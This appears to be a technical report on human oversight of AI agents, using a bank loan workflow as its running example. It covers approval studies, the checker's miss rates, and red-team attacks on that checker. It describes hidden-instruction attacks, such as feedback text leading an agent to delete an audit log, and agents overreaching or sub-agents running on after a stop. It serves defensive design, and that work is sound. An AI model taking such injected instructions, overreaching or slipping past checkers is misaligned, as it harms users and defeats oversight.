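When the reviewer was not shown the observed effects, it prevented harm largely by blocking everything that looked doubtful, including most of the safe twins. Adding a prediction helped it prevent more harm but did not make it better at recognising harmless commands. Oddly, the reviewer did best when it saw the effects without the conversation. That may be specific to these tasks, in which destroying a protected file was always a bad sign. In other work, the user might have asked for the same deletion.

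The list of effects was also short, typically under a kilobyte compared with about 62 kilobytes for the raw log, so a person could read it. Wu and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, but the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also approved fewer unsafe requests when their screen showed the relevant facts.

In the loan workflow, the bank can show the officer the effects of step 7 without posting anything. She should see the letter exactly as the applicant will get it, including the name and address. The income figure should appear beside the line of the pay slip it came from and the deposits on the bank statement. The screen should also show when the letter will leave and that she cannot recall it afterwards, since Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed.

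The order in which the officer sees these things also matters. People are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record a view first. The officer might read the documents and enter an income herself before the draft appears. This takes longer, and early evidence suggests people dislike systems that make them do it, so the bank might reserve it for refusals. For smaller changes, such as forty updates to customer records, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing the whole batch at once as a before-and-after comparison.

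### What people do with approval requests

Much of the public data on how people answer approval requests comes from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for single actions. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval.

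A 97% approval rate could still reflect careful reading, because a careful reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if those 97 were harmless. Users evidently do object to some requests, as they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions.

The two figures don't show that people catch more errors in plans, because nobody counted how many of the plans and actions were bad. A user may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way, but she is unlikely to have such a preference about a request to list the files in a folder. Approving a plan can also give false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

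### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure a catch rate, researchers need errors they already know about. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers thought they were joining a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

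The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that the testers had refused.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

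If the testers and the checker had both reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the checker caught alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is six commands, too few to measure the gap precisely.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This drop is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Turan had only assumed. It also suggests that fatigue was the smaller part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh, which hourly breaks would not have fixed.

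There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to other reviewers. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so their own files were never at risk and a wrong click had no consequences for them. A loan officer, by contrast, is trained in what she reviews and may have to explain her decision to an angry applicant. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to spot than a misread pay slip.

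That clarity may also have helped the checker, which looks for actions that don't match the user's request. A command that researchers insert into a user's task probably has little to do with that request. The checker's 89% may not hold for an action that almost fits the request.

Each session had only one dangerous command, so testers also had no chance to get better at spotting them. This is artificial in one sense, but it is quite close to the bank's problem, because if one letter in 100 is harmful, an officer may go all morning without seeing one.

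### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

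These rates are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions could each include five with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.5%. The published gap could therefore appear even if the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but adds little to it.

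### Rules that users write in advance

If people are poor at answering hundreds of small questions, they might do better setting rules once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

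One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed | Approval requests per person |
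|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 59.6% | 94.1% | 18.0 |
| AI model decides some | 53.9% | 96.9% | 10.0 |
| Person writes rules first | 39.6% | Also high | 10.9 |

The rule-writing group blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its gap with the AI group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

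This is mostly because participants rarely used their rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

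It is unclear why the rule-writers approved more than the other groups. They saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them, so the groups judged somewhat different requests. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment ended. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nobody asked the assistant to add $12 of travel insurance, but a traveller might be glad that it offered.

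Participants in all three groups felt firmly in control, so a bank would learn little about its reviews from asking officers how confident they are. Yan suggests warning users how many decisions an "ask" rule will send back to them. The system could also detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a narrow rule for that recipient, which the user would have to confirm.

In the AI group, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. The bank's income check could lose much of its value in the same way if it finds a mismatch and simply asks the officer whether to continue. It would be safer to hold the letter until she has corrected the figure or written down why it is right.

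### How the catch rates compare

Put side by side, the human catch rates look like this.

| Reviewers and what they saw | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, a command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, a short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan's participants deciding every action, a plain description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, facts organised by consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

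The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison. Still, people caught the smallest share of bad requests where those were rarest, as they would be at a bank. Among otherwise similar volunteers, a better screen raised the share caught. A real officer's catch rate could plausibly be above or below the 20% at which the bank's reviews break even.

### Handing routine decisions to a checker

Results like these have persuaded many companies that people should not answer routine requests. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to the Singapore Consensus, and both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness. Practice has changed quickly since April, when Wang, Li and Tian's survey reported that no product trusted an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. In August 2026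 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

Auto mode allows file reading and edits inside the user's project without a check. It sends most other actions to a separate AI model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from this model so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also hides the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then does a slower check of anything it would block. The agent gets the reason for a block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

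In earlier tests by Anthropic, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up some work, for example, does not cover overwriting its history. Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still advises people to review such changes themselves.

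Outside researchers have found the checker considerably weaker on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests, and it missed most of the actions that went too far. This was partly because agents could do the same damage by editing project files, and the checker did not review those edits. But it also missed most of the bad actions it did review. Wu and colleagues found that it let through most of the harm hidden inside tools, although they ran it with a different AI model from the one Anthropic uses. Both tests concentrated on difficult cases, so their miss rates do not apply to ordinary work.

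Anthropic commissioned two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the checker. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened checker caught about half of those it had previously missed. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions. No attempt succeeded in auto mode, but hardly any succeeded against the latest models without the checker either, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

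In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that the checker is better than constant prompts. He points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he would like more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. At the bank, the agent that reads pay slips would then be unable to send letters, whatever a checker or an officer decided.

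### Blind spots, accountability and skill

Wang, Li and Tian object that a checker built from an AI model can share the weaknesses of the agent it guards, so text that deceives the agent may also deceive the checker. A checker also can't know a preference that the user never expressed, however capable it becomes. Hiding what the agent has read from the checker reduces the first problem, but it also prevents the checker from verifying some actions. For example, if a user asks to cancel "my job" on a shared computer, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

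This is a strong argument against relying on AI checkers alone, but a weaker one for sending everything to people, because people shared blind spots with the checker in Anthropic's study. A bank can get more independence by using a different kind of check. Software that compares income with deposits follows a fixed rule, so the wording of a letter can't stop it from detecting a mismatch. It will miss every error that leaves those two figures in agreement.

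The bank also needs a person who can answer when an applicant asks why it refused her, because a checker cannot be held accountable. An officer's name on an approval provides little accountability if she had only ten seconds and one line of text to review. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers should not benefit from the output they approve, which would rule out an officer who earns a commission on each loan. If the bank releases small approvals automatically, it should name the manager who is accountable for the rules behind them.

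The hardest objection to settle is that reviewers may lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need when it fails. A bank officer who no longer handles ordinary applications may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like, and so her ability to recognise an odd one. Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own accounts, so nobody yet knows how fast bank officers' skills would fade.

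Routine approvals are unlikely to preserve those skills, since clicking through drafts gives people little practice in assessing an applicant. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and enforced breaks. They also propose planting known errors among real cases to show when attention has slipped. The bank could have each officer decide a few applications a week from the original documents, with the agent's draft hidden until she has finished.

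## Pausing, changing, stopping and undoing a running workflow

A loan officer who notices a wrong income figure can act on it only through a part of the software that accepts her instruction. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), an international technical specification, defines a control point as a part of a system's interface where someone can apply control. It can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. In the loan workflow, the officer's "approve" button is a control point, and so is the command that holds all outgoing letters.

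Under TS 8200, a person can control an AI system only if it shows her what state it is in and accepts and carries out her instructions. A stop button next to a screen that shows only "in progress" meets the second condition but not the first. The specification calls a person or other software that uses the control points a controller, so an automated checker that blocks a letter is a controller. A control point becomes an intervention point when somebody on duty has the authority and time to use it.

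Handing control from the agent to a person takes time and can cause errors. If the officer corrects the income while the agent is still writing to the same case file, the agent may overwrite her figure. The software should lock the agent out of the case when she opens it, and show her that it has done so.

### A pause, step by step

Suppose the agent has drafted a refusal and calls the tool that sends letters. A well-built pause then has seven steps.

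1. Intercept the call. Software between the agent and the mailing tool catches the request before the tool receives it.
2. Save the state. The workflow stores the case file, the exact call and its place in the run, so the agent's program can shut down while the officer is at lunch.
3. Notify the reviewer. The officer gets a message that links to the letter and the documents behind it.
4. Record the decision. The workflow stores her answer, her name and the time before it does anything else.
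5. Recheck the conditions. The software looks for changes since she decided. The applicant may have withdrawn, for example.
6. Execute the call exactly as she approved it.
7. Resume the run. The agent gets confirmation of dispatch and goes on to update the customer record.

Developers can easily leave out the fifth step because they approve test calls within seconds, before anything has had time to change. In a real queue, a call may wait for hours. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a standard series of checks for every tool call, modelled on how an operating system handles requests from programs. The checks cover the call's format, the company's policy, risks such as too much sensitive data leaving the company, and the remaining budget. The tool then runs with as little access as possible, and the software checks the result and logs the reason for its decision. If a call has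 waited for approval, the bank should run these checks after the officer answers, even if it also ran them before.

The first step, like any review, can't depend on the agent's cooperation. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each tool call. If the call needs approval and none is pending, the system blocks it and sends the agent an error message with the reason. To save time, the system stores its verdicts and can return one in under 5 milliseconds when the same call comes up again. Reusing verdicts would suit a rule that depends only on the call, such as a ban on writing to employers, but would be unsafe for a rule that depends on the case, because the case may have changed since the first verdict.

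### Making the pause hold

An approval should cover one exact action. If the workflow stores only that the officer approved case 4417, the approval still looks valid after the agent rewrites the letter. To prevent this, the software can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the content changes. It computes the hash from the letter, the recipient and the decision, stores it with the approval, and computes it again just before sending. If the two codes differ, the software returns the letter to the officer.

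Approving a tool by name alone is much weaker than also checking the details of each call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program are running. Most numbers are routine maintenance, but zero shuts the service down. The paper's gateway therefore checks the details of each call as well as the tool's name. It also records a hash of each tool's description when the company approves the tool, so later changes to the description can be detected.

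Approvals should also expire. If an officer approves a refusal on Friday and the mailing system is down until Tuesday, the applicant may have paid off a debt in the meantime. The bank could make each approval valid for one day and one use.

A crash can also cause a workflow to repeat an action. Suppose the mailing service accepts a letter and the bank's computer fails before the workflow has recorded this. When the run resumes from its saved state, the letter appears unsent, so the workflow sends it again. A second refusal letter is embarrassing, but a second loan payment would be expensive, and a second bureau query would leave another mark on the applicant's file. The usual remedy is to give every action a unique number and have the receiving service carry out only one action per number. The workflow has to create the number before the pause and keep it in the saved state, because the service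 would treat a retry with a new number as a new action.

A workflow needs a default for approval requests that nobody answers. AWS lists requests without a time limit among common mistakes, because the agent may wait forever. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a loan letter, the safe default is not to send it. The bank must not treat the unsent letter as a refused loan, because the applicant would then lose the loan through a decision that nobody made. Waiting can also harm the applicant, who may lose a flat, so the request should reach a second officer well before it expires.

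The gate must also stay closed when part of it fails. If the software can't reach the list of approvals, it should send nothing. Managers may be tempted to let calls through whenever the check doesn't respond, because that keeps the business running. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes another system for intercepting tool calls, with 13 automated tests that check whether the system fails safely when individual components break.

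A system can fail at its job and still be safe, as TS 8200 illustrates with a credit application. An AI component blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. ISO/IEC doesn't treat that failure as proof of an unsafe state. This is reasonable for a single block that somebody soon notices. But a gate that stays shut unnoticed for a week would harm many applicants, so the bank also needs an alarm that goes off when letters stop moving.

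### How current tools pause a run

Most agent frameworks now offer some kind of pause. They differ in which answers a person can give and which software then carries out the action.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers two ways for a user to review an action before it happens. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both with an assistant that books holidays for employees. With user confirmation, the employee sees the dates and clicks "confirm" or "reject", and if she confirms, the agent makes the booking. With return of control, the agent passes the details to the company's own application, which shows the employee a form she can edit and then makes the booking itself.

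Return of control is more flexible, but it leaves the receiving software to check any later changes. Suppose an employee with five days of leave left asks for three. The agent checks the request against her balance and returns control. If she then changes the form to 100 days, the agent does not check again, so the booking software has to catch the error. The bank would face the same problem if an officer typed €80,000 instead of €8,000.

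AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a defence against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. This assumes that the person reads the request. In AWS's *Return control to the agent developer*, each request has a unique number, which the application has to return with its result so that the two can be matched. The instructions don't cover expiry or duplicate execution, so the bank would have to handle both in its own application.

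According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, and AWS now directs them to the newer AgentCore. A bank starting today would therefore need a different product, but both methods of pausing are still useful as design examples.

AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, describes several other tools. AWS Step Functions, which runs workflows, can send a token to an email address or chat channel and wait for it to be returned as a success or a failure. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets the reviewer change the stored data so the next step uses the corrected value. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool stop midway and request more information. In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026)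 describe a similar feature in LangChain, which lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Agno's *User Confirmation* describes a simpler design: the run stops before a marked tool and waits for the application to pass on a decision.

| Tool | Where it pauses | What the person can do | How the run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, user confirmation | Before an action the developer has marked | Confirm or deny | The agent carries out a confirmed action |
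| Bedrock, return of control | Before any action in a marked group | Edit the details, add context | The company's application acts and reports the result |
| Step Functions | At a task that needs approval | Approve or refuse | The token comes back, and the workflow takes the matching route |
| LangGraph | At a chosen step | Approve, send the run another way, change the stored data, replace the tool | The next step uses the data as the person left them |
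| MCP | Partway through a tool's work | Supply or confirm information | The tool continues with the answer |
| Agno | Before a marked tool | Approve or reject | The application tells the run to continue |

LangGraph's approach fits the loan letter best, because the agent can rescore the loan application after an officer corrects the income. With return of control, the bank's own software would have to send the case back to the agent for rescoring.

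### How fast and how reliable interception is

Checking every tool call might slow the agent down. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured the delay in a system they built. Once a developer adds two lines of code, every tool call goes to a separate checking service before it runs. The service extracts all the text from the call, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or data leaks, and applies the company's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. While a call is on hold, the agent can't use any tools or consult its model.

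In the main Aegis example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Instructions hidden in the feedback lead the agent to write a database command that reads the list of users and then deletes the audit log. Aegis checks the command before it runs, whereas software that only records actions would note it after the agent had tried to run it.

Across 1,000 calls, the check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay would not be noticeable. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had compiled, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that joined conditions with "or", a form that attackers also use.

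The delay is the most convincing of these results, but it comes from a local installation, and a remote service would take longer. The measurement also excludes the time a person spends deciding.

The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence, because the researchers drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which the patterns are also meant to match. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything an agent might face, a score of 48 out of 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants could get through, and that Aegis can't stop calls that bypass the software library it modifies. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Aegis, cite these results as evidence that such gates are practical, but accept that independent replication would strengthen the case.

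The bigger gap for the bank is that most harmful letters are not attacks. A refusal based on a misread pay slip contains no suspicious code, so the patterns would not detect it. The bank would have to add its own rule that holds every refusal for an officer to review.

False alarms could also add up. If the bank handles 100 applications a day with about 12 tool calls each, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would mean about 14 harmless calls flagged a day. The real number would depend on the agent's database queries, and developers can make exceptions for particular tools. Without those exceptions, an officer who had to clear these alerts would have less attention for the letters.

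The time limit in Aegis would need changing too. The software checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. If three letters arrive together and an officer spends three minutes on each, the second and third would time out before she decided on them. Five minutes suits a security team watching a dashboard, but a loan officer may need a day to decide.

### Six ways to intervene

A person may want to intervene in a run in several ways, whether or not it has been paused. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, has entries for four functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. A workflow with many steps also needs edit and redirect functions, which let a person act before the agent has finished. The bank could set up the six functions as follows.

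| Intervention | What the person does | What happens to the loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Corrects the monthly income from €4,800 to €3,200 | The agent scores the application again and drafts a new letter |
| Redirect | Tells the agent to take the income from bank statements, because the pay slip is illegible | The run continues by another route and keeps the work that is still valid |
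| Disregard | Sets the agent's draft aside and assesses the application herself | The draft stays on file but has no effect |
| Override | Replaces the agent's refusal with an approval | Her decision goes into the letter and the customer record |
| Reverse | Restores the previous entry in the customer record | The record is as it was before the agent changed it |
| Move to a safe state | Holds all letters and record updates | No application has further effects until a manager restarts the workflow |

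Disregarding and overriding are easy to confuse. An officer who disregards the agent's draft makes her own decision, which may be the same as the agent's. When she overrides it, she replaces the agent's decision with a different one, which the rest of the workflow has to use. The agent could undo her override by rescoring the application overnight and restoring the refusal, so the workflow should mark her decision as final and prevent the agent from changing it.

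The effects of an edit, by contrast, should spread to later steps. If the software can't identify which later outputs used the old income, it has to redo every step after the correction except the credit bureau query. It should reuse the result of that query so that the applicant doesn't get another mark on their credit file.

Interventions can also vary in strength. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off the agent's access to sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that nobody can undo. The bank could slow its letters to two a minute, then block the mailing tool while extraction and scoring continue, and only then stop everything. A manager who isn't sure something is wrong will find it easier to slow the letters than to shut down the whole department's work, so she can act earlier.

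Controls of any strength have to work without the agent's cooperation. If a stop command reaches the agent only as a message, the agent might misread it or ignore it. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's technology regulator recommends running kill switches in a separate layer that the agent can't alter. At the bank, the switch that holds letters should therefore be part of the mailing system.

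### Why stopping halfway can do harm

The six interventions in the table all depend on the workflow being able to stop cleanly. Suppose a manager presses stop just after step 7. The applicant receives an approval, but the customer record still shows no loan, so when she phones the bank, a clerk tells her there is no agreement. This contradiction would not have arisen if the workflow had finished or had never started.

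Large jobs make this worse. If the agent is correcting 3,000 customer records and someone stops it after 1,400, the bank has two sets of records that follow different rules. A monthly billing program that runs that night may charge some customers wrongly. Continuing with a faulty correction could be worse still, so before deciding, the manager has to know what state the records would be in if she stopped the job.

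TS 8200 calls an operation "atomic" if the system is guaranteed to perform either all of it or none of it. Databases can group several changes into one atomic operation, so that a failure partway through cancels them all. The bank should group all the changes to each customer record in this way, so that a stop takes effect only between customers.

Sending the letter and updating the record can't form one atomic operation, because a database can't recall a sent letter. The bank can still reduce the damage by splitting step 8. It first enters "approved, letter pending" in the record, then sends the letter, then changes the entry to "letter sent". If the run stops, the clerk can tell from the entry roughly where things stand, though "letter pending" means that the letter may or may not have gone. TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe. The bank should do the same and check with the mailing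 service before anyone restarts the run.

It therefore helps to have two kinds of stop. An ordinary stop lets each run finish its current operation but prevents it from starting another. An emergency stop cuts off the tools immediately, even if that leaves some work half-finished. The bank would use the emergency stop if letters were going to the wrong people, since every further letter would do more damage than an inconsistent record.

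### Reversing an action or making up for it

Once the workflow has stopped, someone has to deal with what it has already done. A reversal restores the earlier state, as when the bank puts yesterday's entry back in a customer record. A compensating action leaves the original action in place and adds a new one, such as a letter of correction, to offset its effects.

| Agent's action | Can the bank truly reverse it? | Compensating action | What may remain |
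|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau query | Not by itself | Ask the bureau to remove the mark | Other lenders may already have seen it |
| Wrong refusal | No | Send a correction and reopen the application | The applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate |
| Wrong approval | No | Explain the error and offer other terms | The applicant may have spent money on the strength of the letter |
| Wrong record entry | Yes, if nothing has used it | Correct whatever other systems did with it | A customer may have paid a wrong bill |

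The last row shows that the same action can move from one category to the other. For an hour after the update, restoring the old entry may undo it completely. Once the billing program has used the entry, the bank also has to correct the bill, and perhaps refund a payment. ISO/IEC warns that people can't always restore what a system has changed in its surroundings, and says manufacturing needs particular care. A workflow that sends letters has a similar problem.

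Designers can make more actions reversible by having the agent propose changes instead of making them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a "propose" version of every tool that acts. For most repairs to a computer system, the agent would submit a change, and separate software would apply it and keep a history so that it can be undone. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. In the loan workflow, one group could hold all the record changes for one applicant, but the letter would have to stay outside it.

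The order of repairs also matters. The bank should correct the customer record before it sends a letter of correction, so that an applicant who phones about the letter gets the right answer. It should also review compensating actions as carefully as the original ones. If an agent sends letters of correction using the faulty address list that caused the problem, the same strangers will receive a second letter about someone else's finances.

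### How much time there is to stop

A stop is useful only if it takes effect before the harm does. In the simplest form,

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until harm

Suppose the bank sends its 100 letters for the day in one batch, at 20 a minute. Officers have approved every letter, but a fault in the mailing software then pairs each one with the wrong address. An automatic check raises an alarm after 30 seconds. The manager on duty takes 120 seconds to read it and decide, and the mailing system takes 5 seconds to stop. In those 155 seconds, about 52 letters go out.

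Cutting the stop button's delay from 5 seconds to 1 would save only one or two letters, because nearly four-fifths of the time is spent on the decision. Halving the decision time would save 20 letters, but a manager who has to decide within a minute will make more mistakes.

A holding queue changes the calculation more. If each letter waits five minutes before it leaves, the first wrong letter is due to go at 300 seconds. The manager has stopped the queue by 155 seconds, so no letters go out and she has 145 seconds to spare. In general, for as long as the batch lasts,

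letters sent = letters per second × (detection + decision + stopping − holding time)

with the answer set to zero if the bracket is negative.

| Arrangement | Time to full stop | Holding time | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 letters a minute, no queue | 155 s | None | About 52 |
| The same, but the alarm stops the letters automatically | 35 s | None | About 12 |
| 2 letters a minute, no queue | 155 s | None | 5 or 6 |
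| 20 letters a minute, five-minute queue | 155 s | 300 s | None |
| The same, but the alarm comes after 8 minutes | 605 s | 300 s | All 100 |

As the last row shows, the queue helps only with errors that a person or an automated check can detect while the letters are still waiting. Holding the letters for five minutes doesn't help if the bank first learns of an error when an applicant phones the next day. The bank should therefore run its address check on the letters in the queue, and have the alarm hold them automatically while the manager decides. A false alarm would then delay the letters by a few minutes, which hardly matters for a loan letter.

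The stop also has to halt the queue. If the manager stops only the agent, the mailing system will keep sending the letters it already holds, and all 100 in this example could still go out.

Some actions can't be delayed this way. A system that blocks stolen bank cards can't wait five minutes, because a thief could empty an account in that time. Here people can set limits in advance and review the results, but can't approve or stop individual actions. The draft DIN standard has separate entries for the reaction timeframe and for situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

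### What keeps running after a stop

The 5-second limit for stopping is based on the assumption that one command reaches everything. An agent may have started other agents to do parts of its work, placed jobs in queues, and obtained credentials that give software access to a system. All of these can keep working after the main agent stops.

Suppose the loan agent gives each applicant's documents to a separate sub-agent, and one of these sub-agents can write to applicants about missing pay slips. If a manager stops the main agent, that sub-agent may keep sending requests because it is a separate program. A job that the main agent scheduled for midnight will still update the customer records. If the sub-agent has a one-hour credential for the mailing system, the stopping time in the budget grows from 5 seconds to up to 3,600.

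In the worst case, which TS 8200 calls an "out of control state", a system is unsafe and can no longer receive or carry out instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. A sub-agent could end up in this state if it loses its connection to the rest of the workflow but still holds a valid pass. Stop commands can't reach it, but the bank can still keep its actions from taking effect if the mailing system refuses its pass or the pass expires. Passes that last five minutes, and that the workflow renews only while everything is in order, limit how long a lost sub-agent can do damage.

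There is little established guidance on stopping everything a workflow run has started. Bengio and colleagues mention revoking credentials and ending sub-agents and background tasks only as topics for future work on retiring agents. They do describe some measures that reduce the problem. For example, Anthropic's service for hosted agents limits how many levels of sub-agents an agent can create and how many can run at once. Bedrock's return of control adds the sub-agent's name to each request so the answer returns to the right one. The bank would need a similar list of everything each run has started.

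In an emergency stop, the bank should first close the gateway to the mailing system and the customer records, because that prevents further harm whatever is still running. It can then cancel the credentials, remove the queued jobs and end the sub-agents. Ending the main agent first would be a mistake if only that agent had a record of the sub-agents it had started. Staff should also keep the saved states and the contents of the queues, which they will need to find out which applicants the fault affected.

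Restarting needs the same care as resuming after a pause. Approvals from before the stop may be based on the faulty data, so they should lapse. Each run should restart from the last state saved before the fault, and the software should check with the mailing service which letters it has already sent. The manager could then release five letters and examine them before releasing the other 95.

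## What an audit trail must record

Staff who restart a stopped workflow need its records immediately. An applicant, an auditor or a court may ask about a single case months later. The bank should decide what to store based on the questions all of them will ask.

### From an investigator's questions to five measures

In case 4417, for example, the applicant asked for a €12,000 loan. The agent mistook a yearly bonus for monthly income and drafted an approval. An officer noticed the error and sent the draft back. The agent scored the case again with the right income, and a second officer approved a letter offering €8,000. Six months later, the applicant complained that the bank had cut his loan for no reason.

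An investigator would ask what the agent did, what happened between the first draft and the letter, whether the bank followed its own rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the record since. Nian and colleagues turn these questions into five dimensions of auditability, with measures for each. The last column applies them to a plausible but incomplete log of case 4417.

| Dimension | Question | Main measures | Case 4417 |
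|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of required fields kept for those actions | 0.92; 0.75 |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Share of phases visible; number of steps in the missing phases | 0.67; 2 |
| Checkable policies | Did the bank follow its rules? | Share of rules the record can settle | 0.60 |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable back to whoever set them in motion | 0.42 |
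| Trustworthy evidence | Can anyone have changed the record? | Level of protection, from none to digitally signed | Covered in the next section |

To calculate the first measure, the bank has to decide which actions count. Nian and colleagues include tool calls, database queries, approvals and the delegation of work, but not every internal state of the model. Case 4417 has twelve such actions: five document readings, the bureau query, two scorings, the first officer's rejection, the second officer's approval, the letter and the record update. Suppose the rejection button changed the status of the case without writing to the log. Then

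action coverage = recorded actions / relevant actions = 11/12 = 0.92

The second measure concerns how much the log holds about each action. Suppose the bank needs eight fields: the action, its input, its result, the time, who carried it out, whether it succeeded, the version of the rules in force, and a link to the exact content it relied on. If every entry lacks the last two,

record fidelity = average of (fields kept / fields required) over the recorded actions = 6/8 = 0.75

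Fidelity is averaged over recorded actions only, so a bank could raise it by deleting its worst entries. Multiplying the two measures prevents this. The log of case 4417 holds 66 of the 96 fields it should, or 69%. The bank can't count missing actions from the log alone, so it needs an outside source, such as the bureau's invoices or the mailing service's receipts.

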